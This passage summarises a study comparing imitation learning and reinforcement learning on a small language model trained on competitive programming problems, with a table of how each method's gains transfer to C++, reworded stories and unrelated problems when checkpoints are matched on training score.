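More training often improves an agent's scores in both the source and the target, which makes it hard to compare training methods. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare checkpoints with equal source scores. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small language model, on 64 competitive programming problems, using recent problems to reduce the chance that it had seen them in pretraining. They tested it on four sets of 64 problems that had less and less in common with the training set.

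The table compares imitation of written solutions (supervised fine-tuning) with reinforcement learning that rewards programs for passing the tests. Each score is the percentage of correct programs, with eight attempts per problem.

| Test problems | Starting model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems, in Python | 26 | 61 | 60 |
| Same problems, in C++ | 24 | 41 | 54 |
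| Same task with a new story | 29 | 31 | 38 |
| New problem of the same type | 24 | 19 | 33 |
| Unrelated problem | 22 | 22 | 35 |

Imitation and reinforcement learning did equally well on the training problems, but the gap to unrelated problems was 39 points for imitation and 25 for reinforcement learning. Changing the story removed almost all the benefit of imitation. The imitating model then chose the wrong kind of algorithm nearly as often as the starting model did, which suggests it had learned to recognise the wording of each problem more than its structure.

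Comparing checkpoints with different scores on the training problems could have led to the opposite conclusion. The reinforcement learning checkpoint scored 80% on the training problems and 37% on unrelated problems, a gap of 43 points. An early imitation checkpoint had a gap of only 23 points, but it scored lower on both sets, with 42% and 19%.

Reinforcement learning did not always outperform imitation. At a source score of about 40%, imitation scored higher in C++, 41% to 34%. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 256 training problems, and again with a different model, the methods' scores converged on both new problems of the same type and unrelated ones. The study also tests transfer between programming problems, and none of its environments change in response to the agent's actions.

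Comparing models at the same source score can also show that faster training led to worse generalization. Giving a model hints during reinforcement learning brought it to 60% on the training problems in 60 or 70 steps instead of 170. At that score, it did about as well as the model trained without hints when tested in C++ and on new stories, but worse on new problems of the same type and on unrelated ones.
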